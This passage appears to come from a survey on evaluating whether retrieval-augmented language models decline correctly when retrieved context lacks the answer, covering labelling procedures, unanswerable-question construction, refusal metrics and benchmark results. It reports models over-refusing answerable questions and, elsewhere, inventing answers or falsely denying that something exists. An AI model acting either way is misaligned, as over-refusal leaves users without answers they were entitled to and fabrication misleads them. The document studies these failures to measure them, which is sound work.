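Public datasets that mark questions as answerable can't replace the rating, because the context supplied with those questions is often insufficient. Joren and colleagues ran their rater on the answerable part of MuSiQue, where each question requires two to four linked facts, and it classified the context as insufficient in 55.4% of cases. The figure was 56% for HotpotQA, with five retrieved passages per question, and 22.6% for FreshQA, whose creators chose the source pages by hand. A benchmark that counts every refusal on such questions as an error therefore penalises models for correctly declining to answer.

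But the MuSiQue figure could be quite inaccurate. None of the 115 hand-labelled cases came from MuSiQue or HotpotQA, so the 93% accuracy may not hold for those datasets. When Jain and Garimella ran the same prompt with GPT-4o on MuSiQue's answerable questions, its ratings matched the labels only 65% of the time. Either the rater fails to follow MuSiQue's chains of facts or many of the labels are wrong, and only hand-labelling MuSiQue cases could show which.

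Dataset labels can also mark a sufficient context as insufficient. Many benchmarks mark the passages that answer each question, and evaluators often assume that a context without any of them is insufficient. In *Better Retrievers, Worse Labels*, Kochergin and Konovalov (2026) tested this assumption on 858 conversational questions with four retrievers. Of the contexts without a marked passage, 28% of the weakest retriever's and 72% of the strongest retriever's still contained the answer. One question asks why glucose meters don't detect other sugars. The retriever found a passage explaining that the meter's enzyme reacts only to D-glucose, but the benchmark listed that passage as irrelevant, so a model that answered correctly would have lost points for not declining.

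Those percentages depend on a language model's judgment, so Kochergin and Konovalov tested whether another model could answer questions using the disputed contexts. It answered 62–67% correctly, compared with 23–30% when the context was judged truly insufficient and 1% with no documents.

### Labelling one's own cases

A team is better off labelling real questions and contexts from its own system. The following procedure combines the rules above with the practices of several research groups.

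1. Save exactly what the model received: the question, its date and the retrieved passages, with their publication dates if possible. Hide the system's reply from the labellers.
2. Split the question into parts and write down the facts that each part needs, including any that the question takes for granted.
3. Mark the sentence that supplies each fact. Labellers may use common knowledge to interpret a sentence, as with the train to Marseille, but not to supply a missing fact.
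4. Label each part "sufficient", "insufficient" or "conflict". Keep "uncertain" for cases that the labellers really can't decide.

The labels for the parts already show when the evidence is partial, and a single overall label of "partial" is less reliable. Kochergin and Konovalov had two language models label contexts as "yes", "partial" or "no" and measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.44 with all three labels and 0.74 on the cases where both models chose "yes" or "no".

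Contradictory evidence needs its own label. If it were labelled "insufficient", "I found nothing about this" would count as a correct reply even though the system had found two answers. Some apparent contradictions aren't real. *DRAGged into Conflicts* (Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the *Titanic*, which set sail on 10 April 1912 and anchored at Queenstown on 11 April, so passages with these two dates don't conflict about when it set sail. If experts really disagree, for example about whether fasting helps people with diabetes, the system should summarise both sides. If there are two undated handbook pages, and one gives employees 16 weeks and the other 18, the system should report both figures and decline to choose between them.

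When sources disagree because some are older, Cattan and colleagues expect the system to prefer the most recent one. The context is then labelled "sufficient" if it shows which source is newer. Age is a common cause of disagreement. Among 458 questions, chosen partly because they were likely to produce conflicts, Cattan and colleagues found outdated information in 62 and misinformation in only 5.

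A single outdated source is harder to label. By Joren and colleagues' definition, an old handbook that answers the question is sufficient. It is sensible to keep that label and record separately that the handbook is out of date, so that nobody blames the model for the handbook's error. But if the question asks for a current figure that changes often, such as the number of known exoplanets, an old passage supports only the figure for that time, and "insufficient" is the better label.

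Two people should label each case independently. Cattan and colleagues had their two annotators discuss disagreements before a third expert reviewed the result. *Relevance Is Not Sufficiency* (2026) describes a cheaper method in which two model judges apply the rule independently and a third settles disagreements.

Once the hand labels exist, the team can test an automatic rater against them and use it for the remaining cases. The test set needs questions that are about the passage but that the passage doesn't answer, because unrelated questions are too easy to detect. On SQuAD 2.0, Chen and colleagues counted how many of a question's words appeared in the passage. This count separated answerable questions from unrelated ones almost perfectly (0.993), but it scored only 0.573 against unanswerable questions that people had written about the same passage.

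A useful way to check whether the rater is too lenient is to give it contexts that belong to other questions. Kochergin and Konovalov's four smallest judges labelled 7–31% of such contexts sufficient, while one of the larger judges labelled none sufficient. The team should also repeat the comparison with hand labels whenever it changes the rules or the rater. When Mohammadi graded model replies, he agreed with an automatic judge on 28 of 30 items. He then added a category for correct answers that include an unsupported claim, and agreement fell to 18 of 30 in the next round.

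## Testing a system on both answerable and unanswerable questions

A team that can judge whether a context is sufficient can test whether its system declines at the right times, using both answerable and unanswerable questions. In *FDARxBench* (2026), a benchmark on generic drug assessment, ten models declined 96.6% of the unanswerable questions on average. They also declined 17.4% of the answerable questions about a single fact and 28.2% of those that combine several facts. Claude Opus declined the fewest unanswerable questions (77.4%), but also the fewest answerable ones.

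### Four sources of unanswerable questions

A team can write answerable questions from passages in its collection, but unanswerable questions take more work because someone has to confirm that the collection doesn't contain the answer.

The most direct method is to take a question that the collection answers and delete the passage with the answer. *Know Or Not* (Foo, Prasad and Khoo, 2025) automates this. A language model breaks the documents into single facts and writes a question and answer from each. A program removes similar questions, and the system being tested then has to answer each remaining question from a collection that lacks its source fact. This process produced 331 questions from Singapore government material on immigration, pensions, health insurance and driving.

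This method assumes that nothing else in the collection gives the answer. The filter compares wording and meaning, so it can miss an answer that follows from combining two other facts. If a summary page of the staff handbook repeats the 16 weeks of parental leave, deleting the sentence from the leave chapter leaves the question answerable but labelled unanswerable. Before deleting a passage, it is worth searching the rest of the collection for the answer itself and reading the best matches.

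A variant that takes less work replaces the passages with unrelated ones. *Automating Multi-Hop RAG Evaluation via TRIAD* (2026) still tests models this way, with five non-relevant documents per question. But a model can pass by noticing that the text is off-topic. In *Answerability in Retrieval-Augmented Open-Domain Question Answering* (2024), Abdumalikov, Minervini and Kementchedjhieva trained T5-XL, an older language model, to decline when a question came with a randomly chosen passage. It then declined 98.0% of the time on random passages, but only 1.1% of the time on passages that discussed the question without answering it. For example, one question asks who plays King Joffrey, and its passage praises the actor's performance but never names him.

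Adding the unanswerable questions from SQuAD 2.0 to the training data raised the figure from 1.1% to 99.9%. The model had evidently learned a shortcut from the random pairs, which the harder examples removed. But Abdumalikov and colleagues reported results only for unanswerable questions, so the retrained model may also have begun to decline questions it could answer.

Asking about facts newer than the collection gives a firmer guarantee that the questions are unanswerable from it, since a document can't report what happened after it was written. The *Minecraft* questions of Thakur and colleagues work this way. But a model's training data may include these facts, so any such test becomes less reliable as new models train on later text. The wording can also reveal that a question is unanswerable, so Thakur and colleagues dropped questions containing words such as "new" or "recently".

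The third method is to alter an answerable question or its passage, as RefusalBench does. An editor might change a name in the question or remove the key sentence from the passage. The result is a hard test because it stays close to an answerable case, but edits often leave clues that the question is unanswerable. Abdumalikov and colleagues cite a 2019 analysis which found that SQuAD 2.0's unanswerable questions are generally easy to detect, often because they jumble names or rest on false premises. Researchers can check for such clues by training a simple classifier to guess, from the question alone, whether it is answerable. If the classifier does much better than chance, the system under test could be using the same clues.

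Miao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *EnterpriseRAG*, make their cases more natural by starting from real questions from users of company systems. They pair these with documents that are on topic but insufficient to answer them, and experts check the result. They had to construct many of the gaps because few occurred in the logs.

### Generating questions outside the collection

A team can also have a language model write questions that the collection doesn't answer. *Unanswerability Evaluation for Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Peng, Choubey and colleagues, 2024) describes UAEval4RAG, a tool that does this for any collection and covers six categories of request.

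| Category | Example | Why the system can't simply answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Underspecified | "Is a pet allowed?" | The user hasn't said where |
| False presupposition | When did the first Disney resort in Georgia open? | The collection contradicts the assumption that one exists |
| Nonsensical | "How do I turn purple into time?" | The question has no meaning |
| Modality-limited | "Can you show me a photo of Disney?" | The system produces only text |
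| Safety-concerned | A harmful request on the collection's subject | Answering could hurt someone |
| Out-of-database | How much parental leave do contractors get? (the handbook example) | The collection doesn't contain the answer |

For the first five categories, the tool picks a random document, prompts a language model to write a request that fits the category's definition, along with an explanation, and checks the result with a second prompt. For out-of-database questions, the tool extracts key phrases from the collection, finds recent news on them and uses a model to write questions from the news. It then searches the collection for each question and discards those that the retrieved passages answer. Three of the researchers reviewed 100 generated requests for each of two datasets and judged that 92% fitted their category.

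Only the out-of-database category tests refusal for lack of evidence in the sense used here, so an average over all six categories can mislead. When GPT-4o answered from one collection, 52.5% of its replies were acceptable overall, but the rate was 81% for out-of-database questions and 17% for underspecified ones. For questions with false presuppositions, the team should confirm that a passage rules out the assumption. Otherwise, the test will reward denials that the passages don't support.

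UAEval4RAG's method of checking that an answer is missing has two flaws. It checks only the passages that its own search returns, so it labels an answerable question "unanswerable" if the search misses the right passage. The model may also have learned news during training that is missing from the collection. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems on Unanswerable, Uncheatable, Realistic, Multi-hop Queries*, gave UAEval4RAG's out-of-database questions to systems built on GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which answered 26–39% of them correctly although the collection supposedly lacked the answers.

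Liu and colleagues wrote harder questions by combining two to six passages, at least one of them from a recent article outside the collection. The same systems still answered 12–19% of these correctly. Some of the questions are only partly unanswerable, because the collection supplies only some of the facts. The other methods rarely produce questions of this kind.

Each method fails in its own way, so a team should use more than one and report the results separately.

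### A test made from accidental gaps

Do Rosario and colleagues put 18 unanswerable trivia questions to three commercial products. The questions came about by accident. They had collected one web document for each of 1,000 questions, and 18 of the documents turned out not to state the answer. They kept these 18 questions as "knowledge-gap canaries" and counted any answer to one as a violation.

Over the three rounds, CustomGPT.ai's product answered on 9 of its 54 attempts (16.7%), OpenAI's on 12 (22.2%) and Google's on 53 (98.1%). Thirty-three of Google's 53 answers were correct, which raises its score on an ordinary accuracy measure. Google's product had the highest accuracy over all 1,000 questions, at 96.8%, and CustomGPT.ai's had the lowest, at 86.6%. When the products answered, they were almost equally accurate (97.0–98.0%).

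The researchers work for CustomGPT.ai, whose product did best on the canaries. They released their logs and disclosed that they had instructed the other two products to decline when the documents had no answer, but a technical limit prevented them from giving their own product that instruction. That difference should have favoured the competitors. The small sample is a bigger problem. Asking the same 18 questions three times adds little information, and the gap between CustomGPT.ai and OpenAI is only three questions against four. The gap with Google's product, though, is much too large to be chance. Any team can copy the method by checking which of its test questions the document collection doesn't answer.

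### What to measure

Song and colleagues score refusals with two proportions:

refusal precision = correct refusals ÷ all refusals

refusal recall = correct refusals ÷ all unanswerable questions

Low precision means that many of the system's refusals are to questions it could have answered, and low recall means that it often answers when it should decline. The over-refusal rate is the share of answerable questions that the system declines.

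An F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2PR ÷ (P + R), so it is low if either is low. Song and colleagues compute one F1 score for refusing and another for answering. For answering, precision is the share of answered questions that were answerable, and recall is the share of answerable questions that the system answered. Averaging the two F1 scores gives the grounded-refusal F1. It measures only whether the system chose correctly between answering and declining, so a wrong answer to an answerable question counts as a success.

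Their Trust-Score covers the rest. It is the average of three F1 scores:

Trust-Score = (grounded-refusal F1 + answer-correctness F1 + citation F1) ÷ 3

Each reply is scored for correctness by how many reference claims it includes, counting only claims found in the documents. The total score is divided by the number of answered questions for precision, and by the number of answerable questions for recall. Citation recall measures whether the cited documents together support each statement. A citation lowers citation precision if it doesn't support the statement on its own and the other citations support the statement without it.

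*To Answer or to Abstain* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a simpler measure, reliability-aware F1 (RA-F1). It is the harmonic mean of accuracy (correct answers ÷ all questions) and precision (correct answers ÷ all answers given). Precision in this sense is also called selective accuracy, and the share of questions a system answers is called its coverage.

### A worked case

In a hypothetical test, a team asks two systems 70 answerable and 30 unanswerable questions and counts every answer to an unanswerable question as wrong. System A declines 24 unanswerable questions and 14 answerable ones. It answers the other 62 and gets 50 right. Its 12 errors are 6 answers to unanswerable questions and 6 wrong answers to answerable ones. System B answers all 100 questions and gets 58 right.

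| Measure | System A | System B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Refusal precision | 24 ÷ 38 = 63% | Undefined (no refusals) |
| Refusal recall | 24 ÷ 30 = 80% | 0% |
| Over-refusal rate | 14 ÷ 70 = 20% | 0% |
| Grounded-refusal F1 | 0.78 | 0.41 |
| Coverage | 62% | 100% |
| Accuracy | 50% | 58% |
| Selective accuracy | 50 ÷ 62 = 81% | 58% |
| RA-F1 | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Correct answers minus errors | 50 − 12 = 38 | 58 − 42 = 16 |

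A's grounded-refusal F1 is the average of 0.71 for refusing and 0.85 for answering. B gets zero for refusing and 0.82 for answering.

Accuracy ranks B first because refusals and wrong answers both score zero. Subtracting one point per error ranks A first, 38 to 16, and A stays ahead with any penalty above about 0.27 points. With the four-point penalty that Do Rosario and colleagues use, A scores 2 and B scores −110. A program that declined every question would score 0, so A is barely worth using under that penalty.

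RA-F1 separates the two systems only slightly, partly because it gives no credit for a correct refusal. A perfect system would answer all 70 answerable questions and decline the other 30, for an accuracy of 70%, a precision of 100% and an RA-F1 of 0.82. Zhang, Fan and colleagues used the measure on questions that all had known answers, where a perfect system scores 1. Even there, very different refusal rates can produce similar scores. Two of their search agents scored 0.556 and 0.553, although one declined about 1% of the questions and the other 24%.

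The grounded-refusal F1 depends on the share of questions that are unanswerable. If that share is u, a system that always declines scores u ÷ (1 + u). In Song and colleagues' tests, one model declined every question and scored 26 out of 100 on a dataset with 36% unanswerable questions and 41 on one with 71%. Its Trust-Scores on the two datasets were lower, at 9 and 14, because it earned nothing for answers or citations.

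Refusal precision also depends on the share of questions that are unanswerable. If only 5 of every 100 questions from real users are unanswerable, and A behaves as it did in the test, it will correctly decline 4 of them and wrongly decline 19 of the other 95. Its refusal precision would then be 17% instead of 63%. Refusal recall and the over-refusal rate would stay the same, so a team should report these two alongside any combined score. It should also report the counts, so that readers can judge how uncertain the rates are. With 24 correct refusals on 30 unanswerable questions, A's true recall could plausibly be anywhere from about 63% to 90%.

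### How scoring goes wrong

The simplest way to recognise a refusal is to search each reply for set phrases such as "I don't know", but this misses refusals worded differently. *Benchmarking Large Language Models in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2023) scored the same ChatGPT replies by exact phrase and with a language model as judge. Phrase matching gave a refusal rate of 24.67% in English and 5.33% in Chinese, while the judge gave 45% and 43.33%. Small trained classifiers are another option, but *Measuring What Matters* (2025) warns that their generic training data may not match how a particular application refuses.

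Model judges are more flexible, but they can miss refusals or count too many. In *AbstentionBench* (2025), a judge based on Llama 3.3 70B found only 75% of the refusals that people had marked. If a judge missed a quarter of System A's correct refusals, A's measured recall would fall from 80% to 60%. The detector in *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026) marked 43 of 100 replies as refusals where people marked 33, mostly because it gave too much weight to cautious language.

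The scoring software can also fail. In trial runs, Do Rosario and colleagues found that their refusal classifier had stopped working without warning, and that the fallback would have scored every refusal as a wrong answer. Running a few known refusals and answers through the scorer before each test would catch this.

**Hedged answers.** A reply such as "I couldn't find a rule for contractors, but it's probably 16 weeks" both refuses and answers. It is sensible to count this as an answer, because the user leaves with a figure. If the system's policy allows labelled guesses from memory, those guesses need their own category. Thakur and colleagues' judge matched the majority of three human annotators on 96% of replies. The disagreements were mainly about replies that admitted missing knowledge and then denied the premise, which they count as premise denials. Under a looser rule that counted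 every premise denial as a refusal, some of their conclusions about the models changed.

**Partial answers.** If a system answers one part of a question and declines another, the team should label and score the parts separately. Even people find it hard to grade how complete an answer is. When Thakur and colleagues' annotators rated answers as correct, partly correct or incorrect, their agreement had a kappa of only 0.42. Foo and colleagues also used three grades but reported fully and partly correct answers as one figure, which makes a system look more accurate than it is.

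Searching the passages for the reference answer's wording can mislabel a question as answerable, which penalizes a model for correctly declining. In an example from Song and colleagues, the reference answer is that Virginia has 38 state parks, but the search matches "38 miles of the iconic Appalachian Trail". In one of their datasets, this matching alone labels 586 of 1,000 questions answerable, and adding a check that the passage supports the answer reduces that to 295. The model that declined everything scores 41 with the stricter labels and 29 with the looser ones for the same replies.

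A label can also be right for the collection but wrong for the retrieved passages. Suppose the retriever missed the needed passage for 6 of the 14 answerable questions that System A declined, and found it for all the others. The whole system's over-refusal rate is still 20%, because users got no answer to any of the 14. But the model was right to decline those 6, so its own rate is 8 out of 64, or 12.5%. CustomGPT.ai's product declined 289 times on questions that the collection did answer. In 258 of those cases its search had returned no sources, so making the model more willing to answer wouldn't have fixed them.

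If System B correctly answers 10 of the 30 unanswerable questions from training and the grader only compares replies with reference answers, its accuracy rises from 58% to 68%. Whether B should get those points depends on whether the policy allows answers from memory. If the system must use only the retrieved context, each of these answers counts as a missed refusal and earns no points. If answers from memory are allowed, the team should first ask the questions without retrieval and move those that the model reliably answers to the answerable group. The team has to choose the policy before the test because it can determine whether a reply counts as a success or a failure.

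## What language models do when the evidence is missing

In DeclineCraft, the *Minecraft* test by Thakur and colleagues, language models searched a wiki that was too old to contain the answers to 300 of the questions. On average, they declined to answer 56.4% of those questions. For the rest, they made up an answer or stated that the thing in question doesn't exist. How often a model declines varies widely between models and also depends on the search method, the prompt and the kind of gap in the evidence.

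### How DeclineCraft creates a gap

DeclineCraft lets models answer from memory as well as from the retrieved passages, so its unanswerable questions have to cover facts newer than both the models' training data and the passages. The retriever searches 2,642 wiki pages as they stood on 31 March 2025. The 700 answerable questions are about facts from these pages, and the 300 unanswerable ones are about facts from 170 pages created later.

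Every question opens with a short scenario based on the older pages. The copper horse armor question begins with a player riding across the plains and charging a leap over a fence gate, then asks how many armor points the item gives. The scenario draws the retriever towards the older pages. For 71.3% of the unanswerable questions, at least one of the five retrieved passages had been a source for the scenario. When Thakur and colleagues removed the scenarios, the share of unanswerable questions that ten models declined rose from 50.9% to 57.4%. Real users often describe their situation too, so tests with bare questions probably overstate how often models decline unanswerable questions.

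Without retrieval, GPT-OSS 120B scored highest on the 300 questions, at 19.8%, but its knowledge ends in June 2024, before any of the new pages existed. It was presumably guessing from older rules, for example that a copper tool accepts the same enchantments as an iron one. The other models did no better, so there is no sign that any of them had seen the new pages. DeclineCraft counts such guesses as failures, even if they are right and the model calls them only likely, so it would underrate a system that is allowed to offer labelled guesses.

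The 27 models date from late 2024 to 2026 and are mostly small or mid-sized. They include Llama 3.3, GPT-5 mini, Gemini 3 Flash, Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4, but none of the flagship models of late 2026. Thirteen of the 27 can run with or without "thinking" (writing out a chain of reasoning before the answer), so there are 40 configurations. The prompt always tells the model to refuse if it can't find the answer in its sources.

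### One search helps, and further searches undo some of the gain

The table gives averages over the 40 configurations. With repeated search, the model checks whether the first five passages are enough and can trigger up to two more rounds.

| | No retrieval | One search | Repeated search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unanswerable questions: admits the gap | 17.1% | 56.4% | 46.4% |
| Unanswerable questions: denies the premise | 32.4% | 13.8% | 17.5% |
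| Unanswerable questions: gives an answer | 50.5% | 29.8% | 36.1% |
| Answerable questions: attempts an answer | 90.6% | 97.3% | 97.9% |
| Answerable questions: accuracy | 24.3% | 68.5% | 69.3% |

A single search improved the models' behaviour on both kinds of question. It supplied answers that the models couldn't remember, and it seems to have made gaps easier to notice. For example, a list of leather, iron, gold and diamond horse armor may make it obvious that copper is missing. The share of gaps that models admitted rose significantly in 38 of the 40 configurations.

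Repeated search undid about a quarter of that gain and added only 0.8 percentage points of accuracy. One question was about the "archetypes" of the Sulfur Cube, a creature that the older wiki pages don't cover. Without retrieval, GPT-OSS 120B invented three archetypes. After one search, it correctly declined to answer. After further searches, it found the page on a different creature, the Magma Cube, and replied that this was "sometimes called a 'Sulfur Cube'" and came in three sizes.

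Longer contexts probably account for some of the drop in how often models admit that evidence is missing. For 11 models, the rate was 56.8% when a single search retrieved five passages, 51.7% when it retrieved ten, and 44.9% with repeated search. But repeated search also changes the queries and makes the model assess the context before answering, and the experiment can't separate these causes.

Better search can have the same side effect. Thakur and colleagues added a reranker and a step that rewrites the user's question into several search queries, then tested 12 models. Accuracy rose from 70.1% to 71.4%, but the rate at which the models admitted gaps in the evidence fell from 54.7% to 49.8%. That rate fell for all 12 models, although few of the individual changes were large enough to rule out chance. An engineer who checks only accuracy after upgrading a retriever could easily miss the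 extra unsupported answers.

Individual models varied far more than these averages. After one search, Qwen3-Next 80B reported only 13.0% of the gaps in the evidence. Gemma 4 31B without thinking reported 83.3% and still attempted 95.7% of the answerable questions. Gemini 2.5 Flash without thinking reported the most gaps, 87.7%, but attempted only 78.7% of the answerable questions. For example, it declined to answer which creature frightens cave spiders, although the top passage stated that they "are scared of armadillos".

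### Denying that the thing exists

Without retrieval, the models denied the premise of unanswerable questions almost twice as often as they responded that they didn't know. A model that denies copper horse armor exists, for example, presumably infers this from having information on several other kinds but none on that one.

A player who has the item will notice that the denial is wrong. Thakur and colleagues are more concerned about AI agents that act on the reply, because an agent may not detect that the denial is unsupported. Some denials also lead to a second error. For example, Qwen3 32B suggested that the player might have meant golden horse armor and gave the value for that item, 7 points.

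Counting denials as refusals would hide large differences between models. Command A, a 2025 model from Cohere, admitted 69.7% of the gaps after one search, while the Qwen3.5 models from 2026 admitted 35.1%. Including denials would raise these figures to 72.0% and 73.9%.

The prompt didn't include a reminder that the game might contain items newer than the model's knowledge. Thakur and colleagues haven't tested whether adding one would reduce denials, but it would be easy to try.

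### Thinking, size and release date

Without retrieval, reasoning before answering lowered the rate of admitted gaps by an average of 14 percentage points across the 13 models that can switch it on and off. The drop was significant for eight of them, and no model improved significantly.

Most of the lost refusals became premise denials, in which the model rejects the question's premise instead of admitting a gap. Thinking turned 372 refusals into denials and only 51 denials into refusals. If denials counted as refusals, thinking would raise the average refusal rate by 1.9 points, so it didn't make the models answer more of these questions overall.

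After one search, thinking changed the refusal rate by an average of only −0.9 points because opposite effects cancelled out. The rate rose by an average of 11.6 points for the six Qwen3 models and fell by the same amount for the other seven models. For Gemma 4 31B, it fell from 83.3% to 65.0%. Thinking also raised accuracy on answerable questions by an average of 3.4 points, so a team that turns it on for better answers should check how it affects refusals.

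Larger models gave more accurate answers but weren't detectably better at admitting gaps. Among the 20 models with public weights, the rank correlation between size and accuracy was +0.60, where +1 would mean that the two rankings match exactly. The correlation between size and the rate of admitting gaps was −0.24, which chance could easily produce. Release date had no significant correlation with that rate either (−0.16 across all 27 models). With so few models, these tests could miss a modest effect of size or release date.

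Newer models gave fewer outright answers to unanswerable questions. If denying that something exists counts as a refusal, the correlation between refusal rate and release date becomes +0.47, which is significant. Part of the apparent progress therefore comes from models making such denials instead of inventing facts.

### When the evidence is flawed in other ways

DeclineCraft tests only missing facts. RefusalBench, which Muhamed and colleagues released in 2025 and presented at EACL 2026, also covers five other kinds of defect, such as contradictions. The researchers started with questions that strong models could already answer and defined 176 ways to alter a question or its context, each with a low, medium or high intensity. A low-intensity change leaves the question answerable, so the model should still answer it. After a medium- or high-intensity change, the model should refuse.

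Several language models wrote the altered cases, and a case was included only if all of them approved it. An expert then checked 180 cases from each of the two tests and accepted 93.1% of the single-document cases and 88.3% of the multi-document cases. Some labels are therefore probably wrong, especially in the multi-document test.

A refusal counts as correct only if the model also names the right defect. By this measure, Claude 4 Sonnet (2025) did best on the single-document test, with a refusal accuracy of 73.0%. On the multi-document test it scored 36.1%, and the best model, DeepSeek-R1 (also 2025), scored 47.4%. The two tests use different questions and sources, so the number of documents may not explain the whole drop. Claude may also have declined some of the other cases for the wrong reason, so its total refusal rate may be higher than 36.1%. But Muhamed and colleagues report that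 missed refusals also rose sharply on the multi-document test.

When models declined for the wrong reason, the reason they gave was usually missing information. They handled truly missing information fairly well but hardly ever recognised information at the wrong level of detail, such as two salaries when the question asks for an average. Models also handle conflicting evidence poorly, answering too readily on a 2026 benchmark by Zhang and Wu that Mohammadi cites.

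In three model families from 2024, RefusalBench found mixed evidence that larger models refuse more accurately. Refusal accuracy rose from 5.1% to 19.3% between the smallest and largest OLMo 2 models, and it roughly tripled from the 8-billion to the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. It stayed below 17% for every size of Qwen 1.5. Allowing Claude 4 Sonnet up to 4,096 tokens of thinking, about 3,000 words, raised its refusal accuracy by less than one percentage point.

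The type of training made a more consistent difference. Muhamed and colleagues compared OLMo 2 models trained only to imitate example replies (supervised tuning) with versions also trained on pairs of better and worse replies (preference training). Preference training improved refusal accuracy at every size, by a factor of 3.4 for the 7-billion-parameter model. Even so, the best OLMo 2 model got fewer than one refusal in five right. In DeclineCraft, models trained specifically to abstain declined much more often, but they also declined many more answerable questions.

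### Whether models must trade one error for the other

Models that rarely miss a refusal tend to refuse questions they should answer. On RefusalBench's single-document test, the correlation between missed refusals and needless ones was −0.78. GPT-4o is the clearest example, with few missed refusals and many needless ones. Muhamed and colleagues conclude that there is a trade-off between being too cautious and being too permissive.

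A correlation across models doesn't show that any particular model must decline more answerable questions to give fewer unsupported answers, and other results suggest that both errors can fall together. In DeclineCraft, one search increased both how often models admitted gaps in the evidence and how often they attempted answerable questions in 33 of the 40 configurations.

Itai, Hasegawa and colleagues (2026), in *LIT-RAGBench*, found large differences among models from 2025. They wrote 54 answerable and 60 unanswerable questions about fictional companies and people, in Japanese and English, so that no model could answer from memory. Claude Sonnet 4 scored highest on the unanswerable questions, with 95.0% in Japanese and 96.7% in English, but it also declined 14.8% and 37.0% of the answerable ones. GPT-5 scored slightly lower on the unanswerable questions (90.0% and 93.3%) but declined only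 3.7% and 9.3% of the answerable ones. The test is small, and 3.7% is only two questions, but in English Claude Sonnet 4 wrongly declined 20 questions and GPT-5 wrongly declined 5.

These models declined far more often than those in DeclineCraft, and the prompt probably explains part of the difference. Itai and colleagues told models to answer from the given context and to say so when it lacked the evidence. When Thakur and colleagues tried RefusalBench's context-only prompt on a sample of their own questions, models declined 93–99% of the unanswerable ones. They also declined 33–78% of the answerable ones, compared with 5–19% under the usual prompt. Many of those refusals followed the instruction, because the models received only one passage per question, and for more than half of the answerable questions that passage didn't contain the answer.

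### Does retrieval make models decline more or less?

DeclineCraft's main result seems to contradict Joren and colleagues, who reported, based on three models from 2024, that models decline to answer less often with retrieval.

| Model | Declined without retrieval | Declined with retrieval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.1% | 52% |
| GPT-4o | 34.4% | 31.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100% | 18.6% |

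The studies count different things. Joren and colleagues report refusals as a share of all questions, and their datasets contain only questions that have answers. Retrieval makes many of these questions answerable, so a good system should decline fewer of them. Gemini's 100% matches its result on FreshQA, where a perfect system that answered only from the context would have declined the 22.6% of questions with insufficient context. If Gemini's 18.6% comes from the same dataset, its overall refusal rate was close to that 22.6%.

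DeclineCraft's headline rate covers only unanswerable questions. On its answerable questions, retrieval reduced refusals too, from 9.4% to 2.7%. But this difference in counting can't explain the whole conflict. Combining DeclineCraft's 300 unanswerable and 700 answerable questions gives an overall refusal rate of about

0.3 × 17.1% + 0.7 × 9.4% = 12% without retrieval

0.3 × 56.4% + 0.7 × 2.7% = 19% with one search

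so refusals still rise when all the questions count.

A more important difference is probably how often the models declined without retrieval. DeclineCraft's models rarely did, so their rate had plenty of room to rise. Gemini declined every FreshQA question, so its rate could only fall. Some of that fall came from questions with insufficient context. Gemini answered 41.2% of those correctly, so it must have attempted at least that share. Those attempts count as missed refusals only if the system isn't allowed to answer from memory.

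Differences between the questions help explain why models declined at different rates without retrieval. FreshQA contains questions about facts that change over time, and Joren and colleagues suggest that this is why models declined so often. Thakur and colleagues removed questions whose wording hinted at something recent, so the remaining questions gave fewer signs that the models' knowledge might be out of date.

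The prompts also differ. With retrieval, Joren and colleagues asked models for an accurate, concise answer based only on the search results. They required the reply to end with "The answer is:" and didn't mention refusing, which probably encouraged models to answer. DeclineCraft's prompts tell models to refuse when the answer is missing, both with and without retrieval.

Joren and colleagues prompted Mistral 7B, a small model from 2024, to reply "I don't know" when uncertain, both with and without retrieval. With retrieval, its refusal rate fell from 29.8% to 11.8% on MuSiQue and rose from 7.6% to 9.2% on HotpotQA, a difference of only eight questions out of 500. So even with the same permission to decline, the effect of retrieval depends on the questions.

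Premise denials don't explain the conflict. Joren and colleagues' grading prompt treats "invalid question" as a refusal, so it may have counted some denials as refusals. But if DeclineCraft also counted denials as refusals, its refusal rate would still rise with retrieval, from 49.5% to 70.2%.

The two studies agree much more closely on cases with insufficient context. Of the 115 cases that experts labelled for Joren and colleagues, 52 had insufficient context. Five models from 2024 declined to answer 50.0–73.1% of these, a range that includes DeclineCraft's average of 56.4%, and answered 15.4–40.4% incorrectly. When the context was sufficient, the same models declined only 1.6–11.1% of the time. Retrieval can therefore lower a system's overall refusal rate while the system still declines mostly when the context is insufficient, so the overall rate alone can't show whether refusals have become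 better or worse.

### Models of late 2026

A newer model won't necessarily decline more readily. *When Confidence Fails* (2026) gave models clinical questions with missing information and included "insufficient information" as an answer option. GPT-4o (2024) chose it in 38.2% of cases, and GPT-5 (2025) in 19.2%. But GPT-5 made fewer of what the study calls unsafe predictions, 18.6% compared with 42.8% for GPT-4o. The study didn't use retrieval, so it shows only how the models respond to incomplete questions.

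*EarthRecord* (2026) tests some of the newest models as agents that use software tools and four decades of satellite images to answer questions about how land has changed. Every answer field accepts "insufficient evidence", which is the correct answer to 12 questions. The agents attempted each of those 12 questions three times. The test also has recognition questions, which usually require looking at the images, and questions that the agents can answer by computation.

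| Model | Declined when evidence was insufficient (36 runs) | Declined recognition questions (219 runs) | Declined computable questions (459 runs) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 35 | 4.2% | 0.0% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 35 | 4.6% | 0.0% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 36 | 29.7% | 0.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 36 | 38.8% | 0.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 33 | 40.2% | 41.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash (2025) | 5 | 0.0% | 0.0% |

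Most of the late-2026 models almost always declined when the evidence was insufficient, unlike Gemini 3 Flash. They did much better than the DeclineCraft average, but the tasks are very different, and an explicit "insufficient evidence" option probably makes declining easier. With only 12 such questions, the test can't reliably distinguish 33 refusals from 36.

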